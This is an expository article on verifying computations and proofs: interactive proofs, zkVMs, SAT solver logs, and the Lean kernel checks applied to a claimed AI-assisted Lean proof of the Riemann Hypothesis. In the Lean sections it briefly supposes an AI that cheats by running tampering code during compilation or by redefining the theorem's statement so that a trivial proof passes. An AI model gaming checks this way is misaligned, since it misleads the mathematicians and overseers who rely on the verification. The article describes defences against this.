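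The second round treats y in the same way. The prover sends 5 − 4y, and the checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6 (5 + 1). The checker then sets y to a random number, say 3, which gives −7. In the last round the prover sends −7z, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −7, and the checker sets z to 10, which gives −70. Finally, the checker calculates g(5, 3, 10) directly. The result is (5 + 3 − 15) × 10 = −70, which matches, so the checker accepts the count of 3 without having added up the eight values.

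A prover who claims that the count is 4 cannot send x + 1, since its values at 0 and 1 add up to only 3. It has to send something else, such as 2x + 1, and then defend the consequences:

| Variable | Honest expression | False expression | Random number | Honest value | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x + 1 | 2x + 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| y | 5 − 4y | 5 + y | 3 | −7 | 8 |
| z | −7z | 8z | 10 | −70 | 80 |

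The false expressions pass every check until the checker calculates g(5, 3, 10) and finds −70 instead of 80. The prover could escape detection only if the honest and false expressions agreed at the random number chosen in some round. Two different straight lines agree at one number at most, so the chance of escaping detection over three rounds is at most 3/101. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) gives the general limit as vd/|F| for v variables, where d is the highest power of any variable and |F| is how many numbers the checker can choose from. In practice |F| is often at least 2¹²⁸, which makes the chance negligible.

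For a formula of size S, the checker's work is proportional to S. The prover's work grows like S² × 2ⁿ for n variables, so with 100 variables nobody could act as the prover by this direct method. Interaction makes the answer easy to check, but somebody still has to compute it. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, blame such naive provers for the lack of practical use. They built a prover around binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing logical formulas, and its proofs take only a constant factor longer than the ordinary counting algorithm. Their title refers to a theorem that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. (Proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge draw on the same theory.)

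AI systems are not yet reliable provers. Shu and colleagues gave ten models 100 tasks in which they had to convince a checker under fixed rules. Forty of the tasks used interactive proofs of this kind. Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 21 of these 40, and GPT-5.6 Terra completed about 9. Some failures came from mishandling the protocol or the tools, and Sol had found the right method in eight of the tasks it failed. Such failures can leave a right answer unproven, but they do not lead the checker to accept a wrong one. The selection process favoured tasks that at least one weaker model had failed, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the models would do on easier tasks.

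### Short proofs that anyone can check

An interactive proof convinces only the person who asked the questions because, as Thaler explains, anyone else reading the transcript cannot tell whether the prover knew the questions in advance. A published result therefore needs a proof that can also convince people who did not take part in the questioning.

Part of the solution comes from the theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCP theorem, from the early 1990s. It shows how to rewrite any fully formal proof so that a reader can check a few randomly chosen places and be confident that the proof is valid. Thaler compares this reader to a lazy journal referee. The rewritten proof is redundant, so one false step in the original causes inconsistencies in a large share of the new text, just as one false count led to wrong values almost everywhere in the sum-check example.

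This alone saves little, because the prover still has to send the whole text. If it sent only the symbols the reader asked for, it could make them up to suit the question. A cryptographic hash function prevents this. It turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and finding two files with the same fingerprint should be infeasible. The prover first publishes the fingerprint of the rewritten proof. It then reveals the requested symbols, with a little extra data to show that they come from that text. In a further step, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover computes the questions by hashing its own earlier messages, so the reader doesn't have to send them.

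The result is a succinct argument, a short file that anyone can check. Specialists call it an argument rather than a proof because convincing files for false claims may exist, though finding one should take more computing power than anyone has. One reason to accept this weaker guarantee is that, according to ZKProof (2020), there is strong evidence that even interactive proofs cannot be this short for general NP statements without cryptographic assumptions.

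### The cost of proving that a program ran correctly

Zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs) produce succinct arguments for ordinary programs. "Zero-knowledge" means that the argument reveals nothing except that the claim is true, although many users care only that it is short. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes how they work. The prover runs the program and fills a large table with the contents of the processor and memory at every step. Polynomial equations express the rules that link the entries. For example, the recorded result of an addition must equal the sum of its two recorded inputs modulo 2³². The prover then produces a short argument that the table satisfies all the equations.

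Producing the argument takes far longer than running the program. In a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, Thaler put the overhead at close to a million times the computation of the original run and estimated that widespread use would require a factor of about 10,000 or less. Some measurements from 2026 are near that level. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) reports median times of 0.0092 seconds to compile randomly generated programs and 78.9 seconds to compile them with an argument, about 8,600 times longer. Ratios for such short runs can mislead, however, because producing an argument takes a large fixed amount of time. *Prezta* (2026) found that the RISC Zero system needed 3.8 seconds to prove the run of an empty program.

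Checking a proof usually takes much less computation than producing one. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, says that checking takes milliseconds on ordinary hardware. But in the compilation experiment, checking took a median of 49.9 seconds, so recompiling the program would have been thousands of times faster. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, found that no type of proving system was best on every measure.

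The large amount of computation needed for proving is easier to justify if many people need to check the same result. Currently, the computers that validate Ethereum each repeat every transaction in a block. *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution* (Neuder, 2026) describes a plan for them to check one argument for the whole block instead.

A long formal proof could also have many readers. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) constructed succinct arguments that someone has a Lean proof of a stated theorem, but it did not support all of Lean. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran an existing Lean checker inside a zkVM. For the theorem that n + m = m + n, checking the proof directly took 2.6 milliseconds, while producing an argument that the checker had accepted it took 120 seconds. Compressing the argument to 4 kilobytes raised the total production time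 to about 16 minutes. Verifying the compressed argument took 0.28 seconds, roughly a hundred times longer than checking the original proof.

Longer proofs could reverse that comparison, because the compressed argument should stay about the same size and take about as long to verify. But it would be hard to produce. If producing the uncompressed version still took roughly 46,000 times as long as checking the formal proof directly, a proof that takes an hour to check would need about five years of computing on the same machine. Many machines could share the work, but for now it is much simpler to give everyone the formal proof and let them run the checker.

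### Proving the wrong computation

Freivalds's test and the sum-check protocol need no unproved assumptions, only random numbers that the prover cannot predict. Succinct arguments also depend on cryptography. In the a16z crypto article, Thaler warns that the security analysis of the Fiat–Shamir transformation uses an idealised hash function, and that in the worst case a carefully verified system could be completely insecure. He adds that zkVMs are full of ordinary bugs. For example, if the equations omit one of the processor's rules, a prover may be able to convince the verifier that an impossible run took place. Formal proofs can reduce this risk, and *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes a Lean library that already covers the sum-check protocol and several other protocols.

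Even a flawless proof system guarantees only that a particular program produced a particular output. In 2026 Google announced more efficient quantum circuits for breaking the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies. It published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits so that others could verify the claim without learning how to carry out the attack (Google Research, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). About two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits announced its own proof of an even better result (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). The firm had exploited bugs in the program that was supposed to check the hidden circuit, rather than making a quantum breakthrough. Its proof correctly showed that the program had approved the claim, but the program was faulty and the claim was false.

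Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. By June other researchers had reproduced and improved the secret circuits, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Now that the circuits are available, people can assess them without relying on Google's program.

The same problem would arise with a succinct argument for a Lean proof. Wang and colleagues' system identifies the exact checker that ran and the formal theorem it accepted. Somebody still has to make sure that this checker has no soundness bug (an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement) and that the formal theorem means what readers think it means.

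## Recorded proofs from exhaustive computer search

Some mathematical questions involve only a finite number of cases, and a computer can settle them by ruling out every one. Satisfiability solvers, or SAT solvers, can log each step as evidence that no case is left. A separate program then checks the log. If every step is valid, the answer is certain, without the small chance of error that a random test leaves. The drawback is that some logs take up hundreds of terabytes.

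A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can each be true or false and searches for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. If it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no such values exist, the user has nothing to check without a log.

### A two-line log

Early in the twentieth century, Issai Schur studied colourings of the whole numbers. Suppose we want to colour each number from 1 to n red or blue so that no a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a + b = c, where a and b can be equal. For n = 4 this is possible, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. For n = 5 it is impossible, which a short log can prove.

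Let x₁ mean that 1 is red, x₂ that 2 is red, and so on. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. Each equation gives two clauses:

| Equation | Not all blue | Not all red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | (1) x₁ or x₂ | (2) not x₁ or not x₂ |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | (3) x₂ or x₄ | (4) not x₂ or not x₄ |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | (5) x₁ or x₃ or x₄ | (6) not x₁ or not x₃ or not x₄ |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | (7) x₁ or x₄ or x₅ | (8) not x₁ or not x₄ or not x₅ |
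| 2 + 3 = 5 | (9) x₂ or x₃ or x₅ | (10) not x₂ or not x₃ or not x₅ |

The equation 1 + 2 = 3 needs no clauses, because 1 and 2 already have different colours. The log adds two more clauses:

| Number | Derived clause | Clauses to use, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | not x₁ | 2, 3, 6, 8, 9 |
| 12 | the empty clause | 11, 1, 4, 5, 7, 10 |

To check clause 11, we suppose that it is false, so 1 is red. Then clause 2 makes 2 blue, clause 3 makes 4 red, clause 6 makes 3 blue and clause 8 makes 5 blue. But clause 9 requires 2, 3 or 5 to be red, so 1 must be blue. To check clause 12, the empty clause, we start with 1 blue. Clause 1 then makes 2 red, clause 4 makes 4 blue, clause 5 makes 3 red and clause 7 makes 5 red, which contradicts clause 10. The empty clause has no alternatives and can never be true, so a log that derives it is a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

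This method is called reverse unit propagation. The checker assumes that the new clause is false, keeps setting any variable that a single clause forces to one value, and accepts the new clause if it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers already derive many clauses that can be checked this way, because they learn one whenever a series of guesses fails.

### Checking a log without searching

The usual log format, DRAT, records the derived clauses but leaves out the last column of the table, so the checker has to find the useful clauses itself. This is easy with ten clauses but slow with millions. DRAT also lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which is safe because removing a condition cannot make a formula unsatisfiable.

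A DRAT log can also add clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as they do not make a solvable formula unsolvable. In the colouring problem, for example, a solver could fix one number as red at the start, because swapping the two colours turns any solution where that number is blue into one where it is red. Such shortcuts can save a great deal of computation, and a checker can test them too.

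The LRAT format numbers the clauses and adds hints listing the earlier clauses that justify each step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), a paper on checking such proofs privately, traces the idea to an earlier format called GRIT. An unverified program can supply the hints, because a wrong hint can only make the check fail.

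Because the checker does no searching, it is small enough for people to prove correct. Yong Kiam Tan and colleagues verified one such checker, cake_lpr, in the proof assistant HOL4. The guarantee extends to its machine code because the compiler is verified too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes another verified checker for LRAT logs, written by AI agents. It ran about eight times faster than cake_lpr on 29 logs, but it relies on an unverified compiler, and the timings come from one laptop that was also doing other work.

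Clauses are a clumsy way to reason about quantities. Suppose x, y and z are each 0 or 1, and at most one of any two can be 1:

x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1, x + z ≤ 1.

Adding these gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≤ 3/2, and since the left side is a whole number, x + y + z ≤ 1. Such conditions are called pseudo-Boolean constraints. VeriPB is a format for logging reasoning with them and a checker for those logs.

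A program designed for graphs can log each deduction as a constraint without changing its methods. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) cites work that does this for finding one graph inside another and for finding the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all connected to each other. *PBLean* (2026) turns VeriPB logs into Lean theorems. It examines Paley graphs, in which the vertices are the remainders modulo a prime and edges join those whose difference is a square. The largest set of vertices with no edges between them has 6 vertices in the 97-vertex graph but only 5 in the larger 101-vertex graph. For each graph, an explicit set shows that this size is possible, and a log shows that no larger size is. Checking the log for the 101-vertex graph took 200 seconds.

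### Mathematical results with very long logs

The best-known result of this kind is about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains a triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Anyone with a computer can check a division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, but the log of the proof that no division works for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

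They first split the problem into a million cases by fixing some of the variables, which let 800 processor cores finish in about two days. Each case has its own log, and one more log shows that the cases cover every possibility. The solutions for 7,824 suggest a partial explanation of why there are none for 7,825. Once symmetry is removed, every solution puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one part and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot join either part. So far, only the search shows that those four numbers must be placed this way.

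*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) solves Schur's problem for five colours. The whole numbers from 1 to 160 can be coloured so that no solution of a + b = c has all its numbers in the same colour, but this is impossible for 1 to 161. The compressed proof log, with hints, takes up 2.18 petabytes.

The third large computation concerns points in the plane, no three of them on a line. In 2024 Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher announced that any 30 such points include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. A set of 29 points without such a hexagon was already known, so 30 is the smallest number that works. In *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024), Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues repeated the computation and used cake_lpr to check each log as the solver wrote it.

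In this comparison, a CPU year means one processor core running for a year:

| Result | Log size | Solving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | almost 200 terabytes | 4 CPU years | 1.8 CPU years |
| Schur number five | 2,180 terabytes, compressed | 14 CPU years | 36 CPU years, including adding the hints |
| Empty hexagon, repeated run | not stored | 3 CPU years in total | included in the total |

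The Pythagorean figure is for an unverified checker. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) regenerated the logs and checked them with a formally verified checker. Adding hints expanded the logs from 175 to 389 terabytes, and the check took 2,608 CPU days, five times as long as generating the logs. Checking has since become much faster. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, it now takes less time than solving when the solver is CaDiCaL.

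Keeping the evidence available is also difficult. The 200 terabytes of logs are hard to download, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which others could regenerate them in about 13,000 CPU hours. Szeider (2026) reports in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* that the link to this file was dead by August 2026. Anyone who wants to check the result without the file has to repeat the search.

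Similar methods can prove that no better algorithm exists, at least for a fixed size of input. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length. In *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015) used a verified checker to confirm that a sorting network for nine items needs 25 comparisons. The original search took more than ten CPU years and produced 27 gigabytes of evidence. The result does not establish the best network for every length, which no finite search could do.

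### From the formula to the question

A log proves that a formula is unsatisfiable, but someone must still show that the formula expresses the mathematical question. Translating the question into a formula is called encoding, and if the encoding contains an error, even a correct log may not answer the question.

Suppose, for example, that the problem behind the two-line log required a and b to be different numbers. The equations 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 would no longer apply, so we could colour 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue. Two colours would be enough for all numbers up to 8. But if a programmer forgot to remove those two equations, the solver would still report that five numbers are too many, and every checker would accept its log.

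The usual defence is to keep the encoding simple enough to read. The program that generated the Pythagorean triples formula has 19 lines, and Heule left the encoding for Schur number five unverified because a dozen lines of code were enough to generate it. This is reasonable for such direct translations, but simple formulas often take too long to solve.

Keller's conjecture in dimension seven needed more ingenuity. In 1930 Keller conjectured that if identical cubes tile a space of any dimension, some two of them must share an entire face. By 2002 mathematicians knew that this was true up to dimension six and false from dimension eight onward. Work before the computer search had shown that the conjecture fails in dimension seven if and only if a certain graph with 6⁷ = 279,936 vertices contains a clique of 128 vertices.

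Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019), in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*, divided the vertices into 128 groups, each of which can contribute only one vertex to a clique, and used variables to describe the vertex chosen from each group. The resulting formula had 39,424 variables and 200,320 clauses. No clique of 128 vertices exists, so the conjecture is true in dimension seven. The team used a verified checker, but the log does not cover their hand proof that most of the coordinates of three vertices can be fixed in advance. That proof relies partly on the theorem for dimension six, and a reader has to check it separately.

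The encoding of the empty hexagon problem was even harder to trust. Points can be anywhere in the plane, but SAT variables have only two values. Heule and Scheucher used one variable for each set of three points, to record whether the path from the first to the second to the third turns clockwise or anticlockwise. They only sketched the argument that these turns are enough to determine whether the points contain an empty hexagon.

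Subercaseaux and colleagues proved it in Lean, starting from the ordinary geometric definitions in Mathlib. They first showed that six points form an empty convex hexagon exactly when every triangle with corners among the six is empty. The turns determine whether a point is inside a triangle, so they also determine whether there is an empty hexagon. They then proved that any set of points can be moved into a standard arrangement, ordered from left to right, while keeping all the turns or reversing all of them. Finally, they showed that 30 points without an empty hexagon would give values that make the formula true. Since the formula is unsatisfiable, no such points exist.

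This work took about 300 hours over three months. The team also found a small error in the original argument, which had used a transformation that does not put the points in the order claimed. They corrected it, and the result still held. They then adapted the encoding to prove that any 17 points, again with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon, possibly with other points inside it. The author who adapted the encoding did not understand that part of the proof, but trusted the result because Lean had checked it.

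Lean itself had not checked the logs. The team added the formula's unsatisfiability to Lean as an assumption, so readers had to trust that cake_lpr had checked the same formula. Szeider's tool removes the need for this assumption by sending the log to a verified checker inside Lean while the solver is still running. It processed 174 terabytes of logs for the hexagon problem without storing any of them, and produced a Lean theorem. The theorem still relies on Lean's compiler, because the kernel accepts the checker's result without repeating the computation. The tool also used about 15 times as much processor time on a 276-megabyte log as the fastest verified checker in Szeider's comparison.

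The hexagon work suggests that *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) is too pessimistic in claiming that nobody can formally guarantee that an encoding is correct. People can prove that almost all of the translation is correct, and then need to judge only whether a short statement about points and hexagons matches what they mean.

### Logs in competitions and software verification

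Organisers of SAT solver competitions use the proof system behind DRAT to validate results. Logs are also useful when AI systems write or modify solvers. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), which concerns solvers that a computer adapts to a particular kind of problem, requires each solver to write a log in one of several agreed formats. If the format is GRAT, a claim that a formula is unsatisfiable counts only if a verified checker accepts the log, even when the program that adds the hints reports success.

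Writing a log usually slows a solver only a little, but sometimes a lot. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) added VeriPB logs to a solver that looks for the best solution rather than any solution. The median slowdown was 19%, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long, and six of the 701 could no longer be solved. Checking the logs was still too slow for practical use, although speeding it up was not part of the project.

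Hardware and software verification rely heavily on unsatisfiable formulas, because such a formula can mean that no input makes a circuit or program violate its specification. For example, Verus checks Rust programs by sending formulas to the solver z3. These formulas can include arithmetic, so a useful log needs more kinds of steps. One kind lists the multipliers that combine several inequalities into a contradiction, much like the prices in the workshop problem.

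Philipp had AI agents build verified checkers for such logs and extend z3 to write them. The checkers accepted the logs for all 3,726 formulas that Verus produced for 20 Rust packages. Checking the logs and the last stage of the translation from program to formula took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus. The ratio ranged from about 0.6 for one large package to 7 for another. The packages were Philipp's own examples and checkers, so the experiment does not show how many formulas from other people's programs would pass.

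Here too, a log can be valid but for the wrong problem. Philipp describes a solver called Sundance that overlooked commands to withdraw earlier conditions. It could therefore find a contradiction involving a condition that no longer applied, and his verified LRAT checker accepted the resulting log. To prevent this, his checkers for Verus read the original commands and allow only conditions that are still in force. The earlier stages of Verus's translation from the Rust program remain unverified.

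## How a proof assistant checks a proof nobody has read

Solver logs only help with questions that can be stated with a finite number of true-or-false variables. The Riemann Hypothesis is about infinitely many zeros of a function on the complex numbers, so it cannot be turned directly into a list of clauses. Lean's language can express nearly all of mathematics, and Lean's kernel checks proofs written in it, just as a log checker checks a solver's log.

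### Statements as types and proofs as terms

Programming languages sort values into types. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a function that counts the letters in a word has the type "word → natural number". Many compilers check that every function receives the type of value it takes, and won't build the program otherwise. Lean uses the same kind of check for proofs. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term (an expression) of that type.

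A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that something holds for every number is a function that takes a number and returns a proof that it holds for that number.

The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* includes a very short theorem, that "p and q" implies "q and p". One way to write it is:

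```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Prop is the type of all statements, and ∧ means "and". The first line is the statement that, given a proof h of p ∧ q, we get a proof of q ∧ p. The second line is the proof, which takes the two parts of h and pairs them in the opposite order. The theorem is therefore a function from proofs of p ∧ q to proofs of q ∧ p.

The kernel works out the type of the second line piece by piece. Since h has type p ∧ q, its right part has type q and its left part has type p. The new pair therefore has type q ∧ p. This is the type at the end of the first line, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the second line kept the two parts in their original order, the pair would have type p ∧ q, and the kernel would reject it.

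The same kind of check can cover infinitely many cases. Lean defines addition by two rules: a + 0 is a, and a + (b + 1) is (a + b) + 1. The kernel confirms 2 + 2 = 4 by applying these rules. It cannot confirm 0 + n = n for every n that way, because neither rule applies until we know whether n is 0 or one more than another number. The proof uses induction, which needs a proof for 0 and a function that turns a proof for any n into a proof for n + 1. For 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. For n + 1, the second rule turns 0 + (n + 1) into (0 + n) + 1, and the proof for n lets us replace 0 + n with n. The kernel checks the proof for 0 and the function instead of testing values of n one by one.

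### Tactics and the programs that write proofs

People rarely write long terms by hand. They use tactics, commands that build a term step by step. For the theorem above, one tactic splits the goal q ∧ p into two smaller goals, and two more prove these using the right and left parts of h. A more powerful tactic, grind, finds the whole proof by itself.

Lean's elaborator runs the tactics and translates the result into a complete term. It is large and users can extend it, whereas the kernel is small, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains. A mistake in a tactic should therefore only waste time, because the kernel checks the finished term without relying on the tactic.

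The Equational Theories Project relied on the kernel in this way on a large scale before the Riemann proof. Its participants took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and determined, for every ordered pair, whether the first law implies the second. For example, the commutative law does not imply the associative law, since averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. Volunteers and automatic provers answered all 22,028,942 of these questions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Equational Theories Project* that human moderators could not have reviewed so many contributions, so Lean checked them.

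### Axioms, gaps and export files

Besides its rules for building terms, Lean has three standard axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Propositional extensionality, written propext, treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound lets mathematicians build a type in which related objects count as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Classical.choice supplies an element of any type that has one, without giving a rule for finding it. Together, these axioms imply that every statement is either true or false, as mathematicians normally assume. The theorem about p and q needs none of them.

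Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of any proof, which helps them plan a long argument before filling in the details. The American Institute of Mathematics uses it to list open problems in Lean. For example, the list includes a full statement of the claim that the Euler–Mascheroni constant is irrational, followed by "sorry". Such a file compiles with a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom, which leaves just as much unproved but doesn't trigger a warning.

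The command #print axioms finds both kinds of gap. It lists every axiom a theorem depends on, whether directly or through other lemmas and definitions. A "sorry" in any of these proofs or definitions appears as an extra axiom. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the proof has no gap, however many files it uses.

A result that relies on an extra axiom still has value, but it is conditional on that axiom. On 29 November 2026 the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's theorem to a wider family of functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check found that the code builds and uses exactly the three outside axioms Axiom Math had declared. These axioms represent theorems from the literature, and somebody still has to confirm that they match what was proved there.

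The listing is not enough if the code's author might be dishonest or an AI system that cheats. Lean is also a programming language, and a Lean file can run other code while it compiles. That code could in principle delete the user's files or tamper with what Lean reports. Checkers can avoid this problem by working from an export, a plain data file that contains every definition, statement and proof term the theorem depends on. Nothing in the export can run. Anyone can write a program in any language to read it, much as anyone can write a checker for a solver's log.

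### Four questions about the Riemann proof

Alpöge's library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a website that maps its contents. Two of those files contain the entire claim. One defines four propositions, including the analogue of the Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The other proves these propositions and the Riemann Hypothesis itself by citing theorems from the rest of the library. Most of the library develops background theory, much of which Mathlib lacked. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reported that a volunteer project found the final argument depends on only 6.6% of the library.

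Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to judge claims that rest on AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His four questions are whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that formal statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities used the same four points to justify their confidence in the Riemann proof.

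Checking that the formal statement matched the hypothesis was unusually easy because Alpöge had not written it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe work on Mathlib that included the statement, well over a year before anyone had a proof. The claim is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is 0 has real part 1/2, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians already knew the function has zeros. The statement also excludes s = 1, because the function has no finite value there and Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one. Experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed this definition, and a reader can compare it with a textbook in a few minutes.

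Checking that the code compiles requires running Lean on all of it, which took 21 hours on a powerful cloud server, according to ITHome. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recorded a full build without errors on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, which rules out a doctored library. By the next day, dozens of people had built the code and obtained the same export, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities.

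A build can succeed without checking the main theorem, because Lean checks only the files that the build includes. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore tells authors to make sure that the build includes the file with that theorem.

### How Comparator matches the theorem to the claim

Even a clean build with a clean list of axioms doesn't show that the library proves the right theorem. Suppose that somewhere in the 17 million lines an author defines a second RiemannHypothesis, which means 1 = 1. A one-line proof would then be enough, and the final theorem would look the same as a real one. Every kernel would accept the proof, because it is a valid proof of 1 = 1.

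Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, catches such substitutions by comparing two sets of files, a challenge and a solution. The challenge is short enough to read. It imports only Mathlib and states the theorems, with "sorry" in place of each proof. The solution is the full library. Comparator checks that each theorem in the challenge appears in the solution with the same name and statement. It also compares every definition the statements use, directly or indirectly, down to Lean's basic notions. The false RiemannHypothesis would fail this comparison. Comparator then checks that the solution uses only permitted axioms and sends its proofs to one or more kernels.

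The Riemann challenge has five theorems, and its export contains 51,692 declarations (definitions, statements and lemmas), nearly all of them from Mathlib and Lean itself. A separately written program, the comparison mode of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that the solution proves all five. Sutherland also found that his challenge file had the same cryptographic fingerprint as one published by another group, so he and that group had tested the library against identical statements.

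Anyone who wants to rely on the result can therefore read the challenge and the Mathlib definitions it depends on, and ignore the library. Misleading names or odd definitions in the library do not matter as long as the kernel confirms that the library proves the five statements in the challenge.

### The checkers and their times

Buzzard's remaining question is whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean, and the usual defence is to run several independently written checkers. On the day of the release, at 22:05 UTC, Sutherland reported these results:

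| Checker | Material checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | compiled files, one by one | accepted all 175,187 | finished about 18:17 UTC |
| lean4lean | compiled files, one by one | accepted all 175,187 | finished about 21:55 UTC |
| nanoda, written in Rust | full export | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | full export | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
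| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | full export | no verdict yet | still running |
| Comparator, complete run | challenge and solution | statements and axioms passed | kernels still running |

A thread is one of the streams of work that a processor handles in parallel. On a single thread, nanoda would take at most about 37 hours and con-leche about three and a half. Sutherland published the export, a 61.6-gigabyte file, with instructions. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it, so the job is heavy for a home computer but easy for a university.

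No checker has found an invalid step in the proof, but some had trouble checking it. On five files, lean4lean reached its default step limit, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older copies of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, declined to check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition that it uses.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the state of the checks on the morning of 22 November. Con-ron had also accepted the proof by then, but the slow runs of Lean's own kernels on the export had not finished, nor had the main Comparator run, which Buzzard was waiting for. The communities' statement of the previous day had already listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. This seems to have been slightly premature, but it makes little practical difference because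 the same kernel had already accepted every compiled file and four other checkers accepted the proof too. The developers of con-leche and con-ron also supply formal proofs that these two checkers cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero".

Maier also reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formal proof about Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, and that the combined result passed a complete Comparator run. Under Robin's inequality, the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × ln ln n, where γ is about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Because the inequality does not involve the zeta function, the test bears on the statement as well as the proof, and anyone who doubts Mathlib's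 definition of that function can rely on the inequality instead.

### A shorter proof and the first explanations

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a rewritten proof of the same five theorems, again with Claude. One edition has about 76,000 lines, and another, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000. Volunteers had tried to shrink the original by deleting unused code, but they removed only about 8% and could not get the result to compile. According to ITHome, Sernau expanded the definitions into one long flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and repackaged it. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude could rewrite freely because the kernel would reject any step that no longer worked.

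The short edition builds in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine with 24 gigabytes of memory if Mathlib is already compiled. It has also passed the checks that were still running on the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a complete Comparator run with six kernels, which took five hours and finished without errors on 26 November. Michael Rubinstein had to run it without Comparator's sandbox, which isolates the code from the rest of the computer, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox. The short edition's five statements are identical to Alpöge's, so verifying the theorems no longer depends on the 17-million-line version.

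Someone reading one line a minute for eight hours a day could read 76,000 lines in a little over five months, so length alone would no longer stop a determined reader. But code written to be as compact as possible is a poor way to learn the argument.

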